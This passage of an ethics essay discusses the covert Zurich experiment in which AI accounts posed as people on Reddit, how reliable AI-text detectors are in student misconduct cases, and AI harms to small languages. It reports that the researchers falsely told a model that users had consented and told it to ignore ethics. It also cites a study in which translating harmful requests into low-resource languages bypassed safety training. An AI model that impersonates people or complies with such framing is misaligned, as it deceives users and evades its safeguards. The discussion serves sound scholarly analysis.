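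Their second test, respect for autonomy, is easier to apply. If A wants to do something to B that would normally infringe B's right to govern herself, B must know the relevant facts and decide for herself whether to allow it. The forum's users didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't decide whether to take part.

A defender could say that an argument doesn't infringe anyone's self-government, because the reader is free to reject it. This is fairly persuasive for a comment about teachers' pay, which readers can judge on its merits whoever wrote it, but it doesn't work for testimony. When someone writes that they were abused at 15, readers have to decide whether to believe them, and a false identity deprives readers of information they need to decide well. So the false identities were a more serious wrong than the undisclosed use of AI, and the users who encountered them have a stronger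 complaint than the other users.

### Lost trust

A consequentialist can agree that the experiment was wrong and still hold that every wrong involves harm. On this view, the critics have overlooked the real damage, which is that people trust the forum less. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still believe they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for people who give mental health support online, participants expected that once such tools were common, readers would start to doubt human-written messages too.

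This loss of trust could be a large harm, but it happened only because users found out about the experiment. Anyone who counts only this experiment's effects therefore has a reason to prefer a successful cover-up to an honest disclosure. A rule-consequentialist can avoid that conclusion by asking what would happen if researchers generally ran secret experiments, since some would certainly come to light.

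Lost trust is at least measurable. A researcher could compare the change in the number of posts on r/ChangeMyView after 26 April 2025 with the change on similar debate forums. If posts fell by 12 per cent there and by 5 per cent elsewhere, the 7-percentage-point difference would be a first estimate of the effect. That estimate would probably be too low, because the news reached the other forums too. The researcher could also count deltas, accusations that someone is a bot, and regular users who stopped posting. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) shows that researchers can measure changes in engagement on Reddit. It found that awards from bots can make users less active, at least for a while, although the researchers warn that they may have had too few users for the nine conditions.

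People post less for many reasons, so a survey experiment would be a useful check. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read about the Zurich study, and everyone would then judge the same set of comments, some by people and some by AI. If those who read about the study were only better at spotting the AI comments, the news would have helped them, since their earlier trust was misplaced. If they also dismissed more of the human comments, that would be a loss, and its size would show how strong the consequentialist's complaint is.

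### Arguing with anonymous strangers

Many people think the outrage was naive. Reddit users go by pseudonyms, nobody checks whether someone who claims to be a survivor is telling the truth, and people who argue there anyway have arguably accepted the risk of being fooled.

Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked accepts the risk that it will be stolen, but doesn't give anyone permission to take it. Posters on r/ChangeMyView agreed to argue on the forum's terms, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. Their willingness to argue with strangers therefore didn't give permission for an AI to pose as a person. Prabhumoye and colleagues make a similar point about implicit consent, which they think can undermine autonomy when nobody has told a person the facts and the reality differs from what that person reasonably expected.

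The objection does help the defence on risk. If people on the forum often meet liars, a few more add little to the danger. Some commenters went further and claimed that nearly everyone on Reddit is a bot. If so, the experiment did hardly any harm, but it was also nearly worthless as research, because the researchers couldn't know that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to people.

### What a finding of wrong still needs

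A critic who argues that the experiment violated users' rights doesn't have to show that it left anyone worse off, but does have to establish several facts, starting with what the researchers did to whom. The archive of the accounts' comments doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, so users can't tell from it whether the researchers profiled them. If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 350 of the 1,061 posts led to a profile of the poster. Those posters have a privacy complaint that the others don't, and the researchers' records would identify them.

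The critic also needs evidence of what people were told. That evidence is strong, because the forum's rules were public and the researchers admitted breaking them. The researchers also told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent", which was false. In the same sentence, they told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, which suggests that they understood how the request would look without consent.

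It is less clear what users would have refused. The moderators would have said no, but they don't speak for all the forum's users, and some posters might have agreed. Researchers could survey people who haven't heard of the experiment on whether they would accept AI replies, invented life stories and a profile of their past posts, with a separate question for each. Suppose 70 per cent would have accepted all three. The other 30 per cent of posters, around 320 people if each post had a different author, would then have been drawn into something they would have refused. The 70 per cent would still have a complaint, because nobody asked them, but it would be weaker.

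## AI-text detectors and accused students: how sure must one be?

Readers of r/ChangeMyView took AI-written comments for human ones. Students face the opposite mistake when a university checks their essays with a text detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. If the detector wrongly flags an essay the student wrote, the student may lose marks or even a degree. If it misses an AI-written essay, the student gets credit for work they didn't do. No detector always avoids both mistakes, so a university has to decide how sure it must be before it punishes anyone.

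### How detectors score an essay

Many detectors use a language model to measure a text's perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each word is given the words before it. "The cat sat on the verdict" has higher perplexity than "the cat sat on the mat". Language models tend to generate probable words, so low perplexity is some evidence that a model wrote the text. But people who write plainly also produce text with low perplexity.

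Other detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and AI essays. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, says that classifiers which learn directly from the raw text are often slightly more accurate, but their decisions are hard to explain and they can do much worse on unfamiliar topics or new models. In Hao's tests, detectors trained on essays by GPT-4 and similar models did poorly at recognising essays by GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models did well, so developers have to keep retraining their detectors.

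Turnitin, a company that universities already used to check for plagiarism, sells one of the best-known detectors. Its percentage score is easy to misread. A score of 80 per cent is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, not an 80 per cent chance that the student cheated. A plagiarism report shows the source that a student copied, so a teacher can check it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors can't offer any similar evidence.

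Universities usually treat a high detector score as a reason to look further. *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, from the University of Melbourne, says it is a mistake to think that high scores automatically lead to allegations. The next step is often an oral examination on the essay (a viva), which may be followed by a hearing before a misconduct panel.

### Error rates since 2023

The best-known evidence of bias is now more than three years old. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5.2 per cent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one of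 the seven detectors.

To find out why, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The rate of flags fell to 11.8 per cent, even though the essays were now partly machine-written. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to 56.7 per cent. The researchers counted those flags as errors too, which is questionable, since ChatGPT had altered the essays. Still, the two results suggest that plain vocabulary was setting off the detectors. The samples were small, the two groups of writers differed in age and subject as well as language, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

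Hao thinks people overreacted to the study by Liang and colleagues, and cites two 2024 studies, which Hao co-wrote, as evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. Hao works for ETS, which runs TOEFL and has an interest in detectors that work. ETS also has many essays written under supervision on known questions, which makes errors easier to measure than in coursework. The findings are compatible, because Liang and colleagues showed that some detectors were biased, and the later studies showed that a detector doesn't have to be.

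A much larger study supports both conclusions. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. For the documents from 2018 to 2022, few of which ChatGPT could have influenced, one detector wrongly flagged every original and another flagged almost none. Editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent but raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent, so whether paying for editing lowers a student's risk of being wrongly flagged might depend on which detector the university uses.

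Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison, so they didn't measure bias between groups. Their false-positive rates don't count AI-written text that a detector misses, so a detector that never flagged anything would have a perfect rate. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents, though it isn't obvious which result the company would have wanted.

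Commercial detectors have done better in recent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that one of them, Pangram, was the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent or less without becoming less accurate. A BFI brief of the same title (2025) reports that open-source detection misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text in the study. But the roughly 2,000 human passages came from blogs, consumer reviews, news articles, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, according to Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school. None were student essays, so a university can't assume that it would get the same false-positive rate.

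### What a flag is worth

To work out how likely a flagged student is to be innocent, a university needs to know what share of essays AI wrote, as well as its detector's error rates. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 90 per cent of those, which is 90 essays, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900, which is 18. Of the 108 students flagged, 18 are innocent, or about 17 per cent, even though the false-positive rate is only 2 per cent.

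People often confuse a detector's false positive rate with the chance that a flagged text is human. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by veryfineprint, a blogger who runs a community for romance readers, reports Pangram's claim of one false positive in 10,000 and concludes that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human. That doesn't follow, because the chance also depends on how many of the texts checked were written by AI. If AI wrote one text in 1,000, a million texts would include 1,000 by AI, of which a detector might catch 900. It would also wrongly flag about 100 of the 999,000 human texts, so one flagged text in ten would be human.

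The base rate, here the share of all essays that AI wrote, connects the two figures. This table shows the percentage of flagged students who are innocent, assuming the detector catches 90 per cent of AI essays.

| False-positive rate | 1% of essays by AI | 10% by AI | 30% by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35% | 5% | 1% |
| 2% | 69% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 50% | 21% |

The bottom row shows the effect of bias. If a detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest essays in some group, and AI wrote a tenth of that group's essays, it flags 90 guilty students and 90 innocent ones for every 1,000 essays. A panel that treats every flag alike will be right about five-sixths of the flagged students in general but only half of those in this group. Nobody knows the base rate at a given university, because undetected cases don't appear in its records.

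The chance of a false flag also grows over a degree. A student who writes 40 essays without AI, each with a 2 per cent risk of a false flag, has a 55 per cent chance of at least one if the risks are independent. The risks are probably correlated, since a student's style changes slowly. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times, and a panel may take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

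Checking an essay with a second detector helps less than one might hope, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same essays. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays as AI-generated. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three at most.

### The cost of each mistake

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that facts alone can't settle questions like whether five chances in six is enough to punish someone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the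 chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat liver had disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer will raise more false alarms, and counting them as healthy will miss more real dangers, so the consequences of error matter well before anyone draws a conclusion. Developers of AI-text detectors also have to classify borderline cases. If a student writes an essay and then lets Grammarly, a writing assistant, rephrase half of it, the developers have to decide whether it counts as AI-written, both when they train the detector and when they measure its errors.

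Rudner's point about the final decision can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that the student is guilty, C1 the cost of a false accusation and C2 the cost of a missed case. Accusing the student has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the accusation is false with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C2. Accusing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

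Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the university should act only if

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a false accusation and a missed case are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is ten times as bad, which is close to the old legal maxim that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent suffers, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. In the example, the probability that a flagged student is guilty is only 90/108, or 0.83. If each missed case counts as one unit of harm, accusing all 108 students would do 18 × 10 = 180 units of harm, while letting them all go would do 90.

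A flag can still justify a private conversation, which harms an innocent student far less than a mark of zero. If holding one with an innocent student is a tenth as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent, and p is above that for every flag in the example. The conversation can then raise or lower p. Raising it from 0.83 (odds of five to one) to above 0.91 (ten to one) takes evidence that is more than twice as likely if the student is guilty than if the student is honest. Suppose 60 per cent of guilty students and 15 per cent of honest ones can't explain their essay in a viva. Failing the viva is then four times as likely for the guilty, which raises the odds to twenty to one and p to 0.95. If the university waits six months and half of the honest students have forgotten what they wrote, failing raises p only to 0.86.

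Someone still has to choose values for C1 and C2, and people will disagree about them. The harm of a false accusation falls almost entirely on one student, while the harm of a missed case is easy to underrate because it is spread across honest classmates, future employers and anyone who relies on the degree. A justice-based critic will also ask whether the false accusations fall mostly on students writing in a second language, as they would if 10 per cent of those students were falsely accused and only 2 per cent of everyone else.

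### Accused students before courts and ombudsmen

The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university. The standard is the balance of probability, which amounts to a threshold of one half, so a flag that gives a probability of 0.83 would easily meet it. But the OIA asks for more than this standard seems to require. It also tells universities to understand the limits of detection software, weigh the software's results against other evidence, and consider whether those results might be biased against a disabled student or one whose first language isn't English.

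OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whose essay got a high Turnitin score. The panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript of the viva showed only that the student had used Google to look up synonyms. The OIA partly upheld the complaint. Its reasons included the university's failure to ask for drafts or consider whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) says a substantial body of research shows that detectors are less reliable for them, but this overstates the evidence on Turnitin. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested it, and the company has reported a significant difference only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. The university should still have considered the question, though it couldn't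 have settled it just by consulting published research.

In another case, the OIA upheld the complaint of a student who failed a viva held long after they submitted the work. A third student, who is autistic, pointed out that the software had earlier flagged an essay that the university agreed was honestly written. The OIA found that the panel hadn't properly considered the student's plans and notes, and when the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct. These cases show how panels can go wrong, but not how often, since students who accept a finding or get a light penalty seldom complain to an ombudsman.

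Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, took Adelphi University in New York to court after Turnitin's AI detector gave his essay a score of 100 per cent. His parents had run it through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at zero. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge annulled the university's finding against him. She relied on an email in which the professor seemed to back away from the accusation, on the university's failure to consider the other two results, and on the fact that the official who issued the decision also handled the appeal. She didn't rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, so the case is better evidence about Adelphi's procedure than about detectors.

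In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for disputes between students and universities, set a stricter standard. It held that universities must establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. Lawyers rarely put a number on that phrase, but if it means a probability of at least 95%, the standard implies that a false finding of fraud is at least 19 times as bad as a missed case.

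All three Dutch cases depended on faulty references, which language models often invent, rather than on a detector score. OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026) reported on 12 August that a Groningen student had won his case. He said that ChatGPT had garbled his bibliography when he asked it to reorganise the entries, and he had an earlier version without the errors. The university thought three further references in the main text were also invented, but the judge searched for them online and found all three sources.

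A Maastricht student with dyslexia blamed her errors on a poor internet connection, haste and incomplete notes. The judge checked her notes, couldn't find the errors there, and concluded that fraud was the best explanation even though the evidence wasn't conclusive. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt. The best of several explanations can still be fairly weak, particularly when dyslexia makes it difficult for the student to copy titles and dates.

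### The gatecrasher

Many philosophers and lawyers think guilt requires more than a high enough p, which is all the argument has asked for so far. If AI wrote 30 per cent of the essays instead of 10, the same flag from the same detector would put p at 0.95 instead of 0.83. A student could then be punished for an essay that would have been safe the year before, only because more classmates had cheated. A rights-based critic will say that each student is entitled to a judgment on what they did themselves, and that no percentage is high enough to replace it.

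The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the thousand people watching a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. Nobody issued tickets. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of admission. He more likely than not didn't pay, so by the ordinary civil standard they should win. They could win in the same way against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Most people find this absurd, and still object if 990 of the spectators climbed the fence.

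Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), thought the gatecrasher statistics lacked a causal connection to what the accused man did. If a witness saw him climb over, his climbing helped to cause the testimony. His climbing didn't cause the other 500 people to climb, so a court that relied on the numbers would be right about him only by luck. A detector score is better evidence by her test, because if AI wrote the essay, that caused the predictable wording the detector picked up. But the wording may instead be predictable because the student learned English at 16, in which case the score has nothing to do with cheating, and a panel can't tell which happened from the score alone.

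David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012, which they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if we would probably not have believed the accusation had it been false. The statistics against the spectator fail this test, because the organisers would have had the same statistics if he had paid. The three think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. If courts convict on statistics about a crowd, a person gains nothing by obeying the law, because the evidence will be the same either way.

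A detector passes this test for most students, because it probably would not have flagged an honest essay. It fails for a student whose ordinary style sets it off every time, since it flags that student's honest work too. The autistic student's earlier false flag is therefore important evidence, and a panel that ignored it would overestimate how strongly the new flag supports the accusation.

Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), asks what we would have to explain if the accusation turned out to be false. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be some reason, such as bad light or a grudge. If the spectator paid, nothing needs explaining, because we already knew that 499 people had. A detector's false positive looks more like the second case. When a maker advertises a 2 per cent error rate, an honest student who gets flagged is one of the 2 per cent. Invented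 references are different, because if the student didn't use AI, we need another explanation for where they came from. Smith's view fits the Dutch cases well, as the judges looked for that explanation and tested it.

The most serious counterargument is that these tests could lead to more innocent people being punished. Suppose eyewitness cases are right 90 per cent of the time and purely statistical ones 99 per cent. A court that accepts only eyewitnesses would then convict ten innocent people in every 100 convictions, compared with one for a court that accepts the statistics. An innocent person who didn't know which kind of case they would face should prefer the statistics. Some courts already accept a DNA match, which is largely statistical evidence, as the main evidence against a suspect. On this view, our unease about the gatecrasher is a habit of mind, and following it leads courts to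 imprison more innocent people.

That is a strong reply to anyone who would rather convict on an unreliable witness than on excellent statistics. It is a much weaker defence of a university that relies on a score alone. Asking for drafts, notes and a prompt viva takes little effort, and each can reveal that a particular flag is false, so skipping them makes the verdict less accurate and less fair. The hard case is a student who kept no drafts, explains the essay passably and has a very high score on an excellent detector. A consequentialist with good data on error rates might convict. A defender of the student's rights has to accept that some guilty students will go free, and so does anyone who uses the formula with a high C1.

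### The investigator's own threshold

People who study whether technology is harmful face the same choice as the misconduct panel. An investigator who calls a harmless detector biased may persuade universities to drop it. The maker then loses sales, honest students compete with classmates who cheat undetected, and teachers rely on hunches, which may be more biased than the software. An investigator who clears a biased detector leaves students to face accusations they don't deserve. Investigators suffer hardly any of this harm themselves, but they do risk their reputations. An academic may gain more from reporting bias, and a company's researcher from finding none.

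Suppose an investigator thinks that clearing a biased detector is four times as bad as condemning a sound one. If C1 is the harm from a false alarm and C2 the harm from false reassurance, the investigator should act once the probability of bias exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The detector's maker might think condemning a sound detector is four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.8. If the evidence makes bias 50 per cent likely, the investigator would withdraw the detector and the maker would keep it, even though they agree on the facts. A similar difference may explain why Liang and colleagues strongly advised against using detectors in education, while Hao replies that we don't ban cars because of car accidents.

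Wrongly concluding that a chatbot is harmful can hurt the users it was helping, while wrongly concluding that it is safe can hurt the few it might make ill. Those few have more to lose, but there may be far fewer of them, so it isn't obvious that the cautious choice is always to treat the chatbot as harmful.

Ordinary statistical practice involves such a choice, though it is not obvious. Researchers usually report a difference only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time, however serious the consequences of an error. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest essays by non-native writers and 2 per cent of those by native writers. A study of 200 essays from each group would fail to find a significant difference roughly four times in five. A university that took "no significant difference" to mean "no bias" would be making students suffer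 because the study was too small.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it, because scientists can't know every use of a result. One might want to be much surer that a vaccine is safe before giving it to children than before giving it to animals, so no single threshold would suit both. Similarly, a detector's maker can't know whether a university will respond to a flag by talking to the student or by expelling them.

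Rudner answered this objection in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.83 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.83, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey could reply that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. This seems right about a person's private beliefs, but a published error rate is a claim that others will rely on, and someone chose the essays, the cut-off and the treatment of borderline cases that produced it. Douglas's rat-liver example is the better argument here, because those choices come before any probability is calculated.

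Jeffrey's division of labour still works for the last step. Jabarian and Imas suggest a similar division, in which whoever uses a detector sets a cap on the false positives they will tolerate. As the table shows, even a cap of 0.5 per cent could mean that one flagged student in 20 is innocent, or one in three. A university that adopts this cap needs an estimate of how many of its students use AI, and the detector's maker needs to publish error rates for the kinds of students whose essays will be checked.

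## Small languages: can neglect and many small contributions count as harm?

In the cases so far, a system did something to particular people, such as flagging a student's essay. Speakers of small languages more often complain that a system serves them badly or not at all, or that thousands of strangers are each doing their language a little damage. Neither complaint fits easily with a definition of harm as a setback to someone's interests, because it is hard to say who caused the setback and who suffered it.

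### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, has had a Wikipedia edition since about 2003. Almost 20 years later, Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned the language, took charge of the edition and its 1,500 or so articles. He found that hardly any of the contributors knew Greenlandic. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that some of the words were meaningless and that one article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles, but people kept pasting in text from machine translators. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, many pages looked plausibly Greenlandic only to outsiders.

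That same month, the committee that opens and closes language editions accepted a proposal to close this one. Its statement, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, mentions "the risk of harm to the Greenlandic language", but the committee also had other reasons. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. Nobody had shown that the articles had changed anyone's Greenlandic, but the committee didn't need much proof because speakers lose very little from the closure of an edition they neither write nor like.

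Judah also collected estimates for other editions. Volunteers working on four African languages thought 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Judah's magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, contained some machine-translated text.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran automatic filters over every Wikipedia edition except English and removed 29 per cent of all articles, most of them near-copies of other articles. They removed 80 per cent of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a Philippine language whose edition is almost entirely bot-written. Yet 113 of the languages with the least data ranked in the best of four quality tiers, so a small edition needn't be a bad one. This ranking may overstate their quality, because the filters check for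 repetition and foreign scripts and would pass an article in original but meaningless Greenlandic.

Some small Wikipedia editions are doing well. The Wikipedia in Nawat, a language of El Salvador, became an official edition in January 2026 after 16 years as a trial project. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) credits this to a group that revived the project by training and organising volunteers.

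Larger Wikipedia editions have tightened their rules on AI. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that users of the German edition voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to ban AI-written text. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the English edition accepts a machine translation if the editor knows the foreign language well enough to check it. That rule wouldn't have helped the Greenlandic edition, where contributors could read the original but not the translation. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that the rule also binds only the English edition. Each edition needs editors who can write and enforce its own rules, and the Greenlandic one had a single active administrator.

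### The suspected loop

The fear of harm to the language itself depends on a feedback loop. A company trains a model on web text, some of it in bad Greenlandic. The model produces more bad Greenlandic, people publish it, and the company trains its next model on that. Researchers have measured parts of this loop in various languages, but nobody seems to have measured the whole loop in one language.

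The claim with the best evidence is that bad text gets into training data. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a widely used public collection of web text. Of about 144,000 pages, 42.2 per cent came from genuine Yiddish sources, at least 29.8 per cent appeared to be machine translations, and 21.9 per cent were in Hebrew.

An older study, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), covers many more languages. It matched 6.4 billion translated sentences in 90 languages, using web data from 2017 to 2020. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines had made them. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the least data appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

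From this, Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages (those with little digital text) is machine-generated. That is plausible but partly inferred. They compared translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and they couldn't work out what share of all text had a translation for the 36 languages with the least data.

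It is less clear that bad text makes models worse. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages, once on the full Wikipedia edition and once on a filtered version. Most scores differed by less than five points. Filtering improved the Cebuano model by 12 per cent but made the one for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, worse by about as much, probably because it left too little text. These results suggest that most of the bad text made little difference. The Yiddish model that Katz and colleagues trained on carefully chosen sources beat open models of similar size and wrote more natural Yiddish. But they trained it on about 915 million words, three times what mC4 labels as Yiddish, so the improvement may come from the quantity of text as well as its quality.

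The Wikipedia cases show that people publish faulty output, but nobody knows how much of it there is in most small languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of AI-written pages across the web, but warns that its figure for non-English pages doesn't describe any individual language, partly because detectors work better in some languages than in others.

The claim that later models then deteriorate rests mainly on theory and small experiments. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that when each model learns from its predecessor's output, errors build up unless the amount of training text grows every round. A small language can't easily supply that growth, although in practice developers can also add human writing and remove bad text. In a preliminary test in *Position* (2026), researchers added 5,000 generated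 samples per language to a collection of text, and the low-resource languages shifted most.

Nobody has measured whether any of this changes how people speak or write. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about the Chinese language Hakka, calls the effect on communities "an empirical question".

### How much worse the service is

The gap in performance is easier to establish. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported scores on an exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The model got about 91 per cent in Spanish and 81 per cent in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a harder exam in 29 languages, showed gaps of up to 24.3 percentage points. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps, but neither exam included Greenlandic.

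A gap of a few points may come from the test instead of the model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model scored 95.6 per cent on school mathematics problems that people had translated into Greek and 90.7 per cent on a set translated by machine. Translation scores need similar caution. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) reports that nobody has validated its automatic measures for translation from low-resource languages into English.

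One of the clearest comparisons in medicine is from 2021, when Taira and colleagues had speakers of seven languages check Google's translations of emergency-room instructions. They judged 94 per cent of the Spanish translations accurate, but only 55 per cent of the Armenian ones. In one instruction recommending ibuprofen for pain, "ibuprofen" was translated into Armenian as "anti-tank missile". Translation software has improved a great deal since, so the percentages are out of date, but few hospitals could spot an error like that in a language none of their staff can read.

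Safety training can also fail to carry over between languages. In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and other low-resource languages. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of them in at least one of these languages, and with under 1 per cent in English. That model is long out of date too. Such a gap also puts many people who don't speak the language at risk, since anyone can run a request through a translator.

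At least one person has suffered a serious documented loss. Andrew Deck reported in *Rest of World* in 2023 that an American court had refused asylum to a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written statement didn't match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through an event alone, but the statement seemed to mention companions. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The link between the tool's output and her loss is unusually direct.

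Some garbled text comes from people, not machines. The School of Journalism's *AI and Endangered Languages* reports that in 2022 an American agency sent Alaska Natives unintelligible information about disaster relief. Linguists recognised phrases in it from old field notes made in Russia.

### Harmed, or merely not helped?

Suppose a company releases a useful medical chatbot in English and Danish but not in Greenlandic. On the counterfactual comparative account, the release didn't harm Greenlandic speakers, who are no worse off than if the company had released nothing. But they are worse off than if the company had included their language, so the decision to leave it out seems to have harmed them. By the same reasoning, the company has harmed the speakers of thousands of other languages, and you harm everyone you decide not to give money to.

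On the counterfactual account of harm, an act or omission harms someone if they would otherwise have been better off. Philosophers call one objection to this account the omission problem. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. The account implies that Batman harms Robin, but Bradley thinks that merely failing to benefit people doesn't harm them.

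Hanna defends the account in three ways, one of which is to say that it applies only to events. If it never occurs to Batman to give Robin $100, nothing happens, so nothing has harmed Robin. The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha replied in 2018 that this rewards people who never think of others. A company that had never heard of Greenlandic would not have harmed its speakers by leaving it out, while one that considered adding it and decided against it might have, which seems backwards.

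Hanna also argues that even when somebody decides against helping, the help might not have come without that decision. If the company hadn't ruled out Greenlandic in March, it might have stayed undecided. De Villiers-Botha objects that indecision doesn't leave anyone better off than receiving the benefit would. But if Greenlandic speakers would have got nothing either way, the decision didn't make them worse off, which is all Hanna's argument needs. De Villiers-Botha's other objection is stronger: Hanna gives no method for working out what would have happened instead. An investigator would have to look for a budget, a prototype or a launch date.

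Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs, and explains that Batman had meant to hand them over but changed his mind because of the Joker. De Villiers-Botha answers that the Joker makes no difference, since without him Batman has still only failed to give a present.

She thinks the account fails because our judgements about harm depend on ideas about well-being that the account tries to do without. A rich person who refuses a starving person a life-saving meal may well harm them, but someone who keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them away doesn't seem to harm anyone. If that is right, leaving Greenlandic out of an emergency-alert system could harm its speakers even though leaving it out of a video game doesn't.

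Neglect can also lead to a more ordinary kind of harm. If a hospital dismisses its interpreters because a translation tool works well in Spanish, patients who speak a smaller language lose help they used to have.

### Worse off than what?

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose a hospital tool correctly translates 70 of 100 instructions into a small language, and 95 into Spanish. Without any translation, patients would work out 40. A rival tool built by speakers of the language would translate 80 correctly.

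The hospital's tool is clearly better than nothing if we count only the instructions that patients understand. But patients without a translation usually know they haven't understood and can ask, while a wrong translation may look right. If a wrong translation is three times as bad as none, the tool's 30 errors count as 90, compared with 60 for the instructions patients couldn't work out by themselves.

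| Baseline | If an error is as bad as a gap | If an error is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 30 better off | 30 worse off |
| Best available tool | 10 worse off | 30 worse off |
| Same accuracy as Spanish | 25 worse off | 75 worse off |

The best available tool seems the right baseline for judging the hospital, since the hospital could have chosen it. The company that made the worse tool is more fairly judged against a baseline of no translation at all, unless it drove its better rival out of business.

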